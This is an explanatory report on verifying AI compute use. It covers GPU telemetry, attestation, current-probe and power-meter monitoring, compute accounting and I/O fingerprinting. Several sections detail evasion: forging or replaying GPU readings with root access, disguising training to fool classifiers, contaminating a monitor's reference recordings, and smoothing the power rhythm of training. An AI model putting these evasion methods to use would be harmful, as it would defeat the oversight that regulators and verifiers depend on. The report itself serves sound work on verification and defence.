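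Stopping a large training job by mistake can cost far more than letting a small unauthorized job continue for another day. Chen and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figures for training its V3 model, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours at an estimated cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. If staff wrongly stop a job on 8,000 GPUs, and it loses an hour of progress since its last checkpoint and another hour restarting, the mistake wastes 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at the same price.

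Suspending the job may be no better, because programs that constantly exchange results can crash if the others stop responding for too long.

Whether to stop a job before reaching its owner depends on how likely the alert is to be right. If 59 percent of alerts are right, stopping the job immediately makes sense when waiting would do more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. If only 1.6 percent are right, waiting would have to do about 62 times as much harm.

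If the owner of an eight-GPU job is away for a day, waiting for them wastes 192 GPU-hours if the job is unauthorized. Stopping the job loses 16 GPU-hours if it is legitimate, assuming the same two-hour loss. Waiting could therefore waste 12 times as many GPU-hours as a mistaken stop would lose, so staff should stop the job after a confirmed alert but not after a first alert. For the 8,000-GPU job, an hour spent finding the owner could waste 8,000 GPU-hours, half of what a mistaken stop would lose. Staff should therefore call the owner before stopping the job, and the owner of a job that size should be easy to find.

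This calculation counts only computing time. If a job may be copying model weights or customer data, an hour's delay could do much more damage. In that case, staff can block the job's connections to outside networks while they investigate, which is often less disruptive than stopping the job.

Automatic suspension is reasonable for small jobs when two different checks both flag them. For large jobs, a person should decide whether to suspend, and the operator needs someone on call at all hours to do so.

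### The privacy of users

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because NVML readings contain no code, training data or model weights. Collecting these readings is less intrusive than reading people's files, but it can still compromise privacy, since a classifier is meant to learn something about a job that its owner may not have disclosed. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* cites studies that used monitoring data to identify which application was running. More detailed measurements can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network.

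*Penrose* (Davies, 2025) proposes a way for chip makers to learn how customers use GPUs without seeing any one customer's activity. The system encrypts the readings and adds them together, so designers can study overall patterns. This helps with chip design but would not suit a security team, which has to trace an alert to a particular job.

An operator has to protect readings that it can link to individuals, because a manager could use them to see when people work and how often their experiments fail. The operator should restrict access to staff who investigate alerts and forbid other uses. It could delete detailed readings after about a month unless they belong to an open case, and keep ordinary job records for longer. A month may be too short for investigating an intrusion discovered years later, but keeping every reading for years would expose far more about people who have done nothing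 wrong.

Tenants also have reason for concern because a cloud provider may be a competitor. A customer developing a new AI model might not want the provider to know when training started or how large the job is. The contract should state which readings the provider collects and whether it may use them for anything besides security and billing. It should also give customers a way to contest an alert before they lose access, except in an emergency.

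## What if the software that reports GPU use cannot be trusted?

Readings such as power draw and utilization usually reach the monitoring system through software on the same server as the GPU. Anyone with root access to that server can change the software so that a busy GPU appears idle or a training job appears to be inference, and even a perfect workload classifier would then give the wrong answer.

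Some malware already falsifies CPU usage readings. Skidmap, a cryptocurrency miner that the security company Trend Micro described in 2019, hides in the Linux kernel. According to MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs hacking techniques, it can fake network and processor statistics so that the machine's CPU load always looks low. GPU readings have the same weakness. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its own use.

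A more careful forger could replay real readings from an approved job while running a different one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier cannot fix this, because the classifier never receives data from the hidden job.

The right defence depends on how much the person falsifying the reports controls. An intruder with root on one server can't normally alter the readings of a power meter elsewhere in the building, but an operator under inspection owns the meter too and can open the server. An outside verifier therefore needs either readings that the GPU itself protects or a sensor that the operator can't tamper with.

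### Taking readings by another route

Many servers already have a second source of readings, the management controller that lets administrators switch a machine off remotely. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that collects power and performance data through these controllers on DGX servers. An intruder who alters the main operating system doesn't automatically control these readings, provided the operator blocks access to the controller from the server itself.

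Comparing the power that GPUs report with the power the server draws can expose a crude forgery. Suppose eight GPUs are mining at 350 watts each but report 35 watts each, as if they were idle. The server would draw about 2,500 watts more than it would if the reports were true. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power as difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware.

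Total power is much less useful for detecting replayed readings, because training and a busy inference service can draw similar amounts. None of these comparisons helps a verifier who distrusts the operator, since the operator runs the controllers and the meters.

### What a GPU can prove about itself

Attestation lets a GPU produce evidence that its owner can't easily forge. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100:

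1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacturing.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware is genuine. It then combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to make a signing key.
3. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs. The report contains 64 records with digests of components such as firmware and configuration settings, along with the driver and firmware versions.
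4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates behind it.
5. The verifier compares the digests with NVIDIA's list of expected values. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

The report doesn't include how long the GPU has worked or what it computed. A genuine GPU with approved firmware can pass every check while running an unauthorized job.

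Attested software could partly solve this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that confidential computing already provides signed evidence of the software a virtual machine started with. An operator could include a monitoring program in that software and have it sign each reading. The verifier would then know that the monitor was unaltered when the virtual machine started. But the evidence covers only what was loaded at the start, so the virtual machine would also have to prevent a user's job from changing the monitor later.

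NVIDIA already sells GPUs that can sign evidence of their identity, firmware and configuration. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks this evidence daily or on demand for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Power, temperature and memory readings come from an ordinary program that the customer installs on the server. The service can help an operator find altered firmware, but an outside verifier would still have to rely on the operator for the usage figures.

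Large jobs are harder to verify because the verifier also needs to know which GPUs are working together. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between them, which extends the protection to jobs on several GPUs. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the B300 model, found that the signed evidence doesn't yet cover the software that manages the switches between GPUs, or the routes programmed into those switches.

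An operator also has physical access to the servers, which attestation isn't designed to withstand. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers with physical access to a server had extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protection systems, and that the same method could undermine NVIDIA's. Intel (2025) responded that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this type. This limit is reasonable for a cloud provider's customers, who mostly worry about remote intruders and dishonest staff, but a treaty inspector most needs protection against an operator with physical access.

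A better solution would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts how much arithmetic the GPU has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and places this one among those that still need research and development. GPUs already have counters for arithmetic operations, but NVIDIA built them to find faults in programs, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's GPUs.

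### Setting the GPU a timed task

Monfared and colleagues tested an approach that doesn't require trusting the server or the GPU. The verifier sends a computing task at an unpredictable moment and checks whether the answer is correct and arrives on time. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Different tasks stress different parts of the GPU, and one tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

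This method suits GPUs that the operator says are idle, because on a GPU with declared work, a late answer might only mean that the declared job was running. A ten-second task every ten minutes would also take up 1.7 percent of a cluster's time, equivalent to about 170 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use rather than proof.

### Measuring a GPU from outside

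An external sensor does not rely on the server's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that built-in features could reveal the most about a chip's use, but insecure chips might need replacing. Verifiers could instead add external devices to the GPUs that operators already have.

In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) used a magnetic sensor to detect cryptocurrency mining. The current in a GPU's power cables creates a magnetic field that varies as the GPU works. The common mining algorithm they studied alternates between calculation and reading from memory, which on one GPU produced a clear peak in the field's frequency spectrum at about 1,500 cycles a second. The peak disappeared when they removed either the calculation or the memory reading. Its frequency depends on the GPU model, so their system estimates it from the GPU's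 specifications.

Tests of the system covered 14 GPU models and more than 23 hours of recordings. It detected over 98 percent of mining on average and wrongly flagged less than 0.7 percent of other activity. The sensor cost about $3 and sat on the outside of the computer's case, connected to a small separate computer with no network access. A remote intruder with root access to the server therefore couldn't alter the sensor's readings, but someone in the room could move it.

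Hidden training is harder to detect than mining because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

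A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it hadn't been trained on. Labeling everything as training would have been right 55 percent of the time. Training stood out mainly because the current briefly drops during the step that updates the model's weights, which depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. To imitate an unfamiliar disguise, they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of these tests. For the hardest disguise, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, a range that reflects variation between language models. Adding a rule that checks for the brief trace of a weight update raised the rate to at least 98 percent. They set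 the rule to cause no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it caused some when they set it on one part of the recordings and tested it on another.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so training that normally takes 30 days would take between 42 and 98 days. The hardest disguise to detect reduced speed by 34 to 69 percent and limited how much of the model the training could change. An operator racing competitors might find these drawbacks too great, but a state that wanted to train a banned model in secret might accept them.

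These results look better than those from NVML readings, where the hardest disguise reduced detection to 43 percent, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different disguises and recordings. The current probe's more important advantage is that the operator can't falsify its readings in software and has to change what the GPU does to produce a different current.

### Learning only the declared work

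A classifier that has to recognize training may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Kimpson's monitor avoids this problem by flagging anything unlike the declared work. For the November 2026 study, Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings, including long continuous ones, to test whether the monitor detected training that started and stopped during approved inference.

The monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began, because the periods were close together and an alarm ends only after several normal readings in a row. The median delay of 3.0 seconds therefore comes from the other 141, which each triggered a new alarm.

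The 8.8 hours of declared work produced one false alarm, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. Only about 28 minutes were inference. No false alarms occurred during inference, but so short a test is still consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. A verifier would need many more hours of busy inference to find out whether the false alarms were manageable.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. These alarms are correct if an agreement requires the operator to declare everything, but if it bans only training, inspectors could waste a lot of time investigating permitted work such as physics simulations.

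### When the reference recordings are wrong

An honest mistake in the reference recordings of declared work can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Some recordings are used to train the monitor on normal activity, and others to set its alarm threshold. If an approved activity appears only in the recordings that set the threshold, it scores as abnormal, and the threshold rises until the activity no longer triggers an alarm. Hidden training that scores as less abnormal than this activity won't trigger one either.

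A dishonest operator could cause the same failure deliberately by secretly training a model while the verifier makes the reference recordings. The monitor then either learns that training is normal or gets a threshold that is too high. In both cases it raises fewer alarms on declared work, so it appears to work better. Kimpson found that a small amount of training in the threshold recordings was enough to hide some disguised training completely.

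Running a known training job as a test exposes an honest mistake, but it may not reveal contaminated recordings. With a slightly raised threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed all of the disguised run that most resembled inference. The test therefore has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

Several precautions would make the reference recordings more reliable:

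- The verifier should supervise the recording and have a way to confirm that nothing else is running. This is difficult, because it is the same problem that the monitor is supposed to solve.
- The recordings should cover several days. A reference from about four minutes of a single day's inference wrongly flagged 29 percent of the inference recorded on other days.
- The verifier should keep some recordings of declared work separate and check that the monitor accepts them.

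Baker and colleagues propose making the reference recordings on the verifier's own hardware, so that the operator can't contaminate them. The monitor would then have to work on GPUs other than the one it learned from, and Kimpson didn't test this.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Recognizing training | Recognizing declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| What it learns from | Labeled examples of training, inference and other work | Recordings of the declared work |
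| What an alarm means | The work looks like training | The work doesn't look like what the operator declared |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | At least 99% for three; 48–88% for the hardest, or at least 98% with the added rule | At least 99.9% for five kinds |
| Main weakness | New disguises, and approved work that resembles training | Faulty or contaminated reference recordings |

Kimpson's method had higher detection rates, but that study didn't test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Until someone tests both methods on the same disguises, it is unclear which is harder to evade.

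Kimpson compared the monitor with a classifier based on Gargiulo and Kulp's design. When the classifier learned from recordings of the same GPU, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, as the monitor did. It raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of declared inference, while the monitor raised none.

Classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did much worse on Kimpson's. One trained without examples of disguised training missed one of the hidden runs. Another, trained with such examples, caught that run but labeled all prompt reading as training. Prompt reading is a normal part of running any language model, so this classifier would be useless for monitoring an inference service. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of the errors, but real clusters would vary too.

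Checking against declared work suits stable services best, so the verifier of a research cluster would have to rely more on recognizing training. A verifier could also use both methods and prioritize investigating work that both differs from the declaration and looks like training.

### From one GPU to a cluster

Both current-probe studies measured a single GPU, whereas the training runs that most concern regulators use thousands. Neither tested one probe on several GPUs or looked at the network traffic between them. Kimpson's language model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The disguises in that study didn't adapt to the monitor, but a determined operator would study the monitor and keep trying. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and say that operators could develop subtler ones. Nobody has published a trial of either method on a production cluster.

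Slower sensors would make the amount of data manageable. At two bytes per reading, 10 million readings a second produce 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 95 percent accurate on undisguised workloads with about 38,000 readings a second, which would produce 6.6 gigabytes per GPU per day. They didn't report how accurate it was on disguised workloads at the slower rate.

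Protecting the sensors may be harder than handling their data. Kimpson assumed the operator couldn't touch the probe, but in a real data center the operator's staff work beside the servers every day. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need work, and expect operators could get around both built-in features and external sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

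A verifier could save money by putting probes on a random sample of GPUs. As with random checks of jobs, if 1 percent of all the GPUs were running hidden training, a sample of 300 would very likely include at least one of them. But an operator who could see the probes would move the hidden training to other GPUs. To prevent this, the verifier could fit identical sealed housings to every server and put probes in only some of them.

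## How much covert compute could a whole data center hide?

A large training run needs so many GPU-hours that a verifier may be able to rule out a forbidden run without identifying every job in a data center, by showing that the jobs it can identify leave too few GPU-hours for one. Researchers call this compute accounting.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which the operator registers its chips and records what each one does. The verifier confirms that the records are true, and the operator then shows that the chips had too little unexplained time to carry out a violation. Inspectors can check the register by counting chips, matching their unique identifiers and installing cameras that show whether anyone adds or removes hardware. They could start these checks as soon as governments let them in.

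Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100 GPUs and the accounts cover 90 days, or 216 million GPU-hours. An agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, a run of that size would take about 70 million GPU-hours. If the verifier confirms that declared jobs used 190 million GPU-hours, only 26 million remain, about 37 percent of what such a run would take.

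At the same rate, however, the operator would accumulate about 105 million unexplained GPU-hours in a year, and could pause and resume a training run to make use of them. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total. Baker and colleagues expect methods with large margins of error to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because AI developers need less computation over time to reach a given capability, while the supply of chips grows.

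### Checking the declared jobs

The simplest way to cheat is to overstate how much compute a declared job used. If a job took 10 million GPU-hours and the operator declares 30 million, the operator can use the other 20 million in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical jobs declared more than once and for calculations in the code that contribute nothing to the result. They consider the useless calculations harder to detect.

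The main check is to run part of a declared job again. Training programs regularly save checkpoints. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, retrains from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests. The match can only be approximate because the same program can give slightly different results on different GPUs, or even in two runs on the same GPU.

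A match doesn't prove that the whole job took place. An operator might join pieces of several training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would fail the check, and a random sample would probably miss them, so the verifier also needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. An operator might also invent a training history. Baker and colleagues propose requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and checking that each checkpoint has partly memorized the data it saw most recently, as real models do. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments.

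Re-running also requires the operator's code, data and model weights. Scher and Thiergart say that, in a tense international situation, these could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Both sides would need a data center they trust to do the checks without leaking anything, and building one would be hard.

Limits on network speed avoid this problem. The operator would divide its GPUs into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the updates that GPUs exchange in ordinary large training runs. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the network equipment, without seeing any code. However, the limits might also block legitimate services that handle images or video, and they would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less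 communication.

### Converting a job into GPU-hours

Re-running a job shows what it computed, but the verifier still has to work out how many GPU-hours it should have taken. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the declared jobs with the chips' total activity.

The verifier can assume that the operator works efficiently. A job of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 28 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 50 percent of their maximum rate. But an honest operator that achieved only 35 percent would use 40 million GPU-hours and be unable to explain 12 million of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators make their programs more efficient. This seems optimistic between rival governments, though it would also save the operator money.

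Alternatively, the verifier can count only the GPU-hours in which physical readings match the declared job, much as the current probes on individual GPUs do. This fails if an operator can finish the job in fewer hours while producing the expected readings for each hour.

The third option is to estimate the total number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Power meters are cheap, and the operator can't falsify a meter that the verifier controls. But the number of operations per joule varies.

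### Why energy says little about the number of operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy an A100 GPU uses for multiplication. The least energy-intensive operations used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each and the most energy-intensive used 19.5, about 25 times as much. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations, depending on the type.

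Most of the difference in energy use comes from the number format. Calculations with 32-bit numbers typically took 13.5 times as much energy as those with 8-bit numbers. The values being multiplied can also change energy use by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Voltage may account for another factor of about 1.5, but this is an estimate because the researchers couldn't control the GPU's clock speed.

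The operator controls all of these, and a power meter doesn't show them. An operator who runs the declared work efficiently can use the energy saved for hidden work, and total power use will still look consistent with the declared work alone.

### Deriving the limit

Kimpson and colleagues turn this into a limit on hidden computation, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really took place. The limit uses these quantities:

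| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C_max | The most operations the GPU could do in the period, using the declared number format | 312 trillion per second |
| h | The share of C_max that the declared work takes up | The operator's choice |
| r_hi, r_lo | The highest and lowest plausible energy cost of a declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | The lowest energy cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
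| ΔE | The uncertainty in overhead, the energy the GPU uses for anything besides computing | 41.2 joules per second |
| γ | The maximum rate of hidden operations divided by that of declared ones | 2 |

The values are for declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast. A hidden operation uses less energy than the 0.786 picojoules given above because its figure excludes the power that the GPU would draw anyway.

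The energy on the meter pays for declared operations, hidden operations and overhead. The verifier can object only if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used. That maximum is r_hi for each declared operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. Hidden work has the most room when the declared operations actually cost r_lo each and the overhead is at its lowest. The spare energy is then:

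(r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + ΔE

Dividing by r_cov gives the number of hidden operations that this energy could pay for. Dividing again by C_max gives the energy limit:

h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE/(r_cov·C_max)

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The capacity limit is therefore:

γ(1 − h)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies.

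An A100 could do 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If declared work runs at 30 percent of capacity, it accounts for 3.37 × 10¹⁷ of them. The uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation comes to about 367,000 joules, and the overhead adds 148,000. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, the combined 515,000 joules could power 1.01 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, or 0.90 of capacity. The capacity limit is higher, at 2 × 0.7 = 1.40, so the energy limit applies.

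| Declared work (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Declared work helps hide covert work, but it also takes up GPU time that covert work could use. Covert compute is therefore limited both by how much the declared work can hide and by how much GPU time is left. These two limits meet at 42 percent, which is the worst case for the verifier. The result can exceed 1 because C_max counts 16-bit operations, while the hidden operations use a faster format.

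### What the A100 results mean

The worst case of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible in practice. To test how much work someone could actually hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of schedules that consumed the same energy, one with only declared work and the other with the same declared work plus hidden operations. The best pair hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is a poor result for the verifier.

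The limit falls if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit |
|---|---|
| The declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the GPU's overhead was that of a GPU already in use | 0.059 |

The last three figures assume that the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU, but nobody has a deployable way to read it from outside yet. Without it, re-running a job doesn't give the right energy use, and the limit stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's GPUs use nearly the same energy as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3 percent between A100s of the same model, but didn't test other hardware.

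A hidden training run would more realistically use 16-bit numbers, because training a leading model in 8-bit integers isn't practical. This assumption alone lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66.

A data center with 100,000 A100s, each with its own trusted meter, could do 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If 0.41 of that were hidden, the covert work would be about 10²⁶ operations, the size of the forbidden run in the earlier example. At 0.059, it would be 1.4 × 10²⁵. The 10²⁶ figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the schedules that reached 0.41 hid low-energy 8-bit operations, and real training would use more energy per operation.

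The amount of covert compute a data center could hide from a single building-wide meter is unknown. The meter also records the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion, and the operator can choose how to spread declared work across the GPUs. The measurements came from the A100's built-in energy counter, and newer GPUs may give different results.

### Detecting the rhythm of training

An energy total doesn't show when the GPUs used the energy. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, so the data center's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm.

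A slow GPU or an overheated server can change the rhythm of training during a run, so searching for one steady frequency works badly. A method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research can follow a frequency as it changes. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second sections, measures the strength of each frequency in each section, and looks for the strongest continuous path through the sections, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a line that drifts slowly, whereas inference spreads its power over many frequencies.

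All the tests used simulated power readings. In the main tests, the dominant workload was either inference or training, with 90 percent of the data center's peak power for AI work. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector found it in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows and wrongly flagged 1 percent of windows without it. The best fixed-frequency method fell from 98 percent to 23 percent under moderate drift.

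The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. A utility meter that reports every 15 minutes would be far too slow.

A 1 percent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows for longer runs. The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no dominant training run.

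They also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Most barely reduced detection, but greatly varying how much work the GPUs did in each training step was more effective. One version of this hid 55 percent of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught every run within six hours. The strongest version hid 73 percent of windows. The test caught at least 87 percent of those runs within a day, but it would probably never have caught 25 of the 200.

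In experiments with a small language model, concealment increased the computation needed to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's errors, by 93 percent for the stronger version and 267 percent for the other. If the increase were the same for a large model, the 70-million-GPU-hour run would need at least 135 million GPU-hours, which would make it much harder to hide from compute accounting. But the small model had only 30 million weights, so the results may not carry over.

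The simulation is the bigger uncertainty. Its model of training uses published measurements of real systems, but nobody has checked its model of inference against real power readings. Some legitimate inference is also rhythmic, such as processing a large batch of documents, and the detector might misclassify it as training. A large battery between the GPUs and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm of training. The verifier could still detect that rhythm by putting a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge at the same rhythm.

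### Why the two power studies agree

One study concerns how much computation took place and the other concerns what pattern it followed, so their conclusions about power meters only seem to conflict. A training run's rhythm can be obvious even when its energy use is consistent with a wide range of operation counts.

A power meter is more useful for enforcing a ban on all training in a data center than a limit on the size of training runs. Under a ban, finding the rhythm of training in the power data is enough to justify an inspection. If small runs are allowed, the verifier expects to see that rhythm and has to find out how large the run is, but energy use is a weak guide to its size.

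### Finding undeclared sites

Both studies assume the verifier knows where the data center is. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers whether the electricity grid could reveal GPUs at undeclared sites.

The smallest site in the study has computing power equal to 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would allow without registration. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American households. Parshall concludes that such a site would stand out on a home's meter. A business with its own meter could draw that much, but a business's power use normally falls at night. Of 796 larger commercial buildings in one sample, only six had a similarly constant load.

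Utilities already search for hidden loads. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, looked for stolen electricity by comparing the amount entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters. Most of the stolen power went to illegal cannabis growers, and BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to the 16-GPU example.

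Grid data is much less useful if the GPUs share a meter with a factory or another large consumer. Inspectors would then have to visit possible sites at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites could each conceal 16 GPUs this way. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 of these sites to finish within two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them in that time, inspectors would need to make roughly 2,650 inspections a year. Under less favorable assumptions, in which small groups of GPUs can also hide at much larger sites, they would need about 6,750 inspections a year.

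Smaller runs are harder to find because they need fewer sites. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the less favorable estimate is almost 40,000 inspections a year. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, carries out roughly 30,000. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize the GPUs when they visit the right building. They also leave out sites that generate their own power, and they depend on trustworthy grid data, which a government hiding its own project might not provide.

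Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. The two methods could also work together, since a missing shipment of chips would give inspectors a reason to search.

### Training split across cloud providers

A developer could also avoid a limit by renting GPUs from several cloud providers and keeping each job below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report.

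One proposal is for cloud providers to verify customers' identities and share basic records of large jobs. Providers already record the number and type of machines, the rental period, and the data that enters and leaves. The proposal's central rule is to add up related jobs. Suppose a customer runs 50 jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations each. Each job is far below a threshold of 10²⁶, but together they total 1.25 × 10²⁶ and would trigger an inspection.

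The rule adds up consecutive jobs, because each could continue training the same model, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. A separate limit on combined speed would catch a developer who had not yet reached the total. Seferis and Fist would set this limit so that a run slow enough to avoid it would take at least three years, by which time its model would probably be out of date. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take three years on about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent of their maximum rate. Many legitimate customers might exceed that speed, so inspections would have to be quick and routine.

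Seferis and Fist base their case for the method on assumptions about what providers can record, and they haven't tested it on real cloud data. Since the method adds up each customer's jobs, it would miss a developer who used several false identities. It could also fail if separate groups of GPUs could train one model with almost no communication. Seferis and Fist consider such training unproven for large models, partly because the experiments they cite used only 32 GPUs.

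Parshall's calculations make the problem look more serious. They suggest that a run of 10²⁶ operations split among 16-GPU sites would need only about 6 percent more sites than if communication caused no delay, assuming each site had enough memory for the model. If each site had only the 1,280 gigabytes that the proposed treaty would allow without registration, the run would need 298 sites, more than twice as many. These figures come from a simulator rather than a training run of that size. The simulated sites still have internet connections of one gigabit a second, so providers might notice regular traffic between them.

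### Recording all data that enters or leaves

A hidden job is of little use to an operator that can't get the result out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records every message crossing the data center's boundary.

The device hashes each message. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and ask the operator to supply the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks whether a declared job could have produced it. The operator can't substitute different data because its hash wouldn't match.

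The device also rewrites some of the message metadata and evens out message timing, since an operator could send data secretly through either. Optical splitters copy the signals so that each side can check the device's work without relying on the other side's processors.

The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If 0.1 percent are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But stolen or secretly trained weights could be a much smaller share of the traffic. A 140-gigabyte model is about 0.013 percent of what a busy 100-gigabit connection carries in a day. If all records were the same size, the verifier would need roughly 23,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the model's records.

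Cankaya and colleagues have published a design rather than a working device. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design assumes that guards and cameras prevent anyone from installing another connection or carrying out a storage drive. It doesn't stop the hidden job from running, so an operator could still use a secretly trained model inside the data center.

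Recording the traffic between GPUs would come closer to revealing the job itself. Baker and colleagues describe devices that copy random samples of this traffic for comparison with the declared program. The most thorough version would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips, and nobody has yet worked out how to reliably reconstruct a whole program from the samples.

### What an ordinary operator could use

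An operator checking its own cluster can read job scripts and install software on every server, so it doesn't need most of these methods. Reconciling GPU activity with job records is far more precise than limits based on energy. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, even the strictest of these limits, 0.059, would allow hidden work equal to the full capacity of 590 GPUs, enough for 36 jobs of 16 GPUs each.

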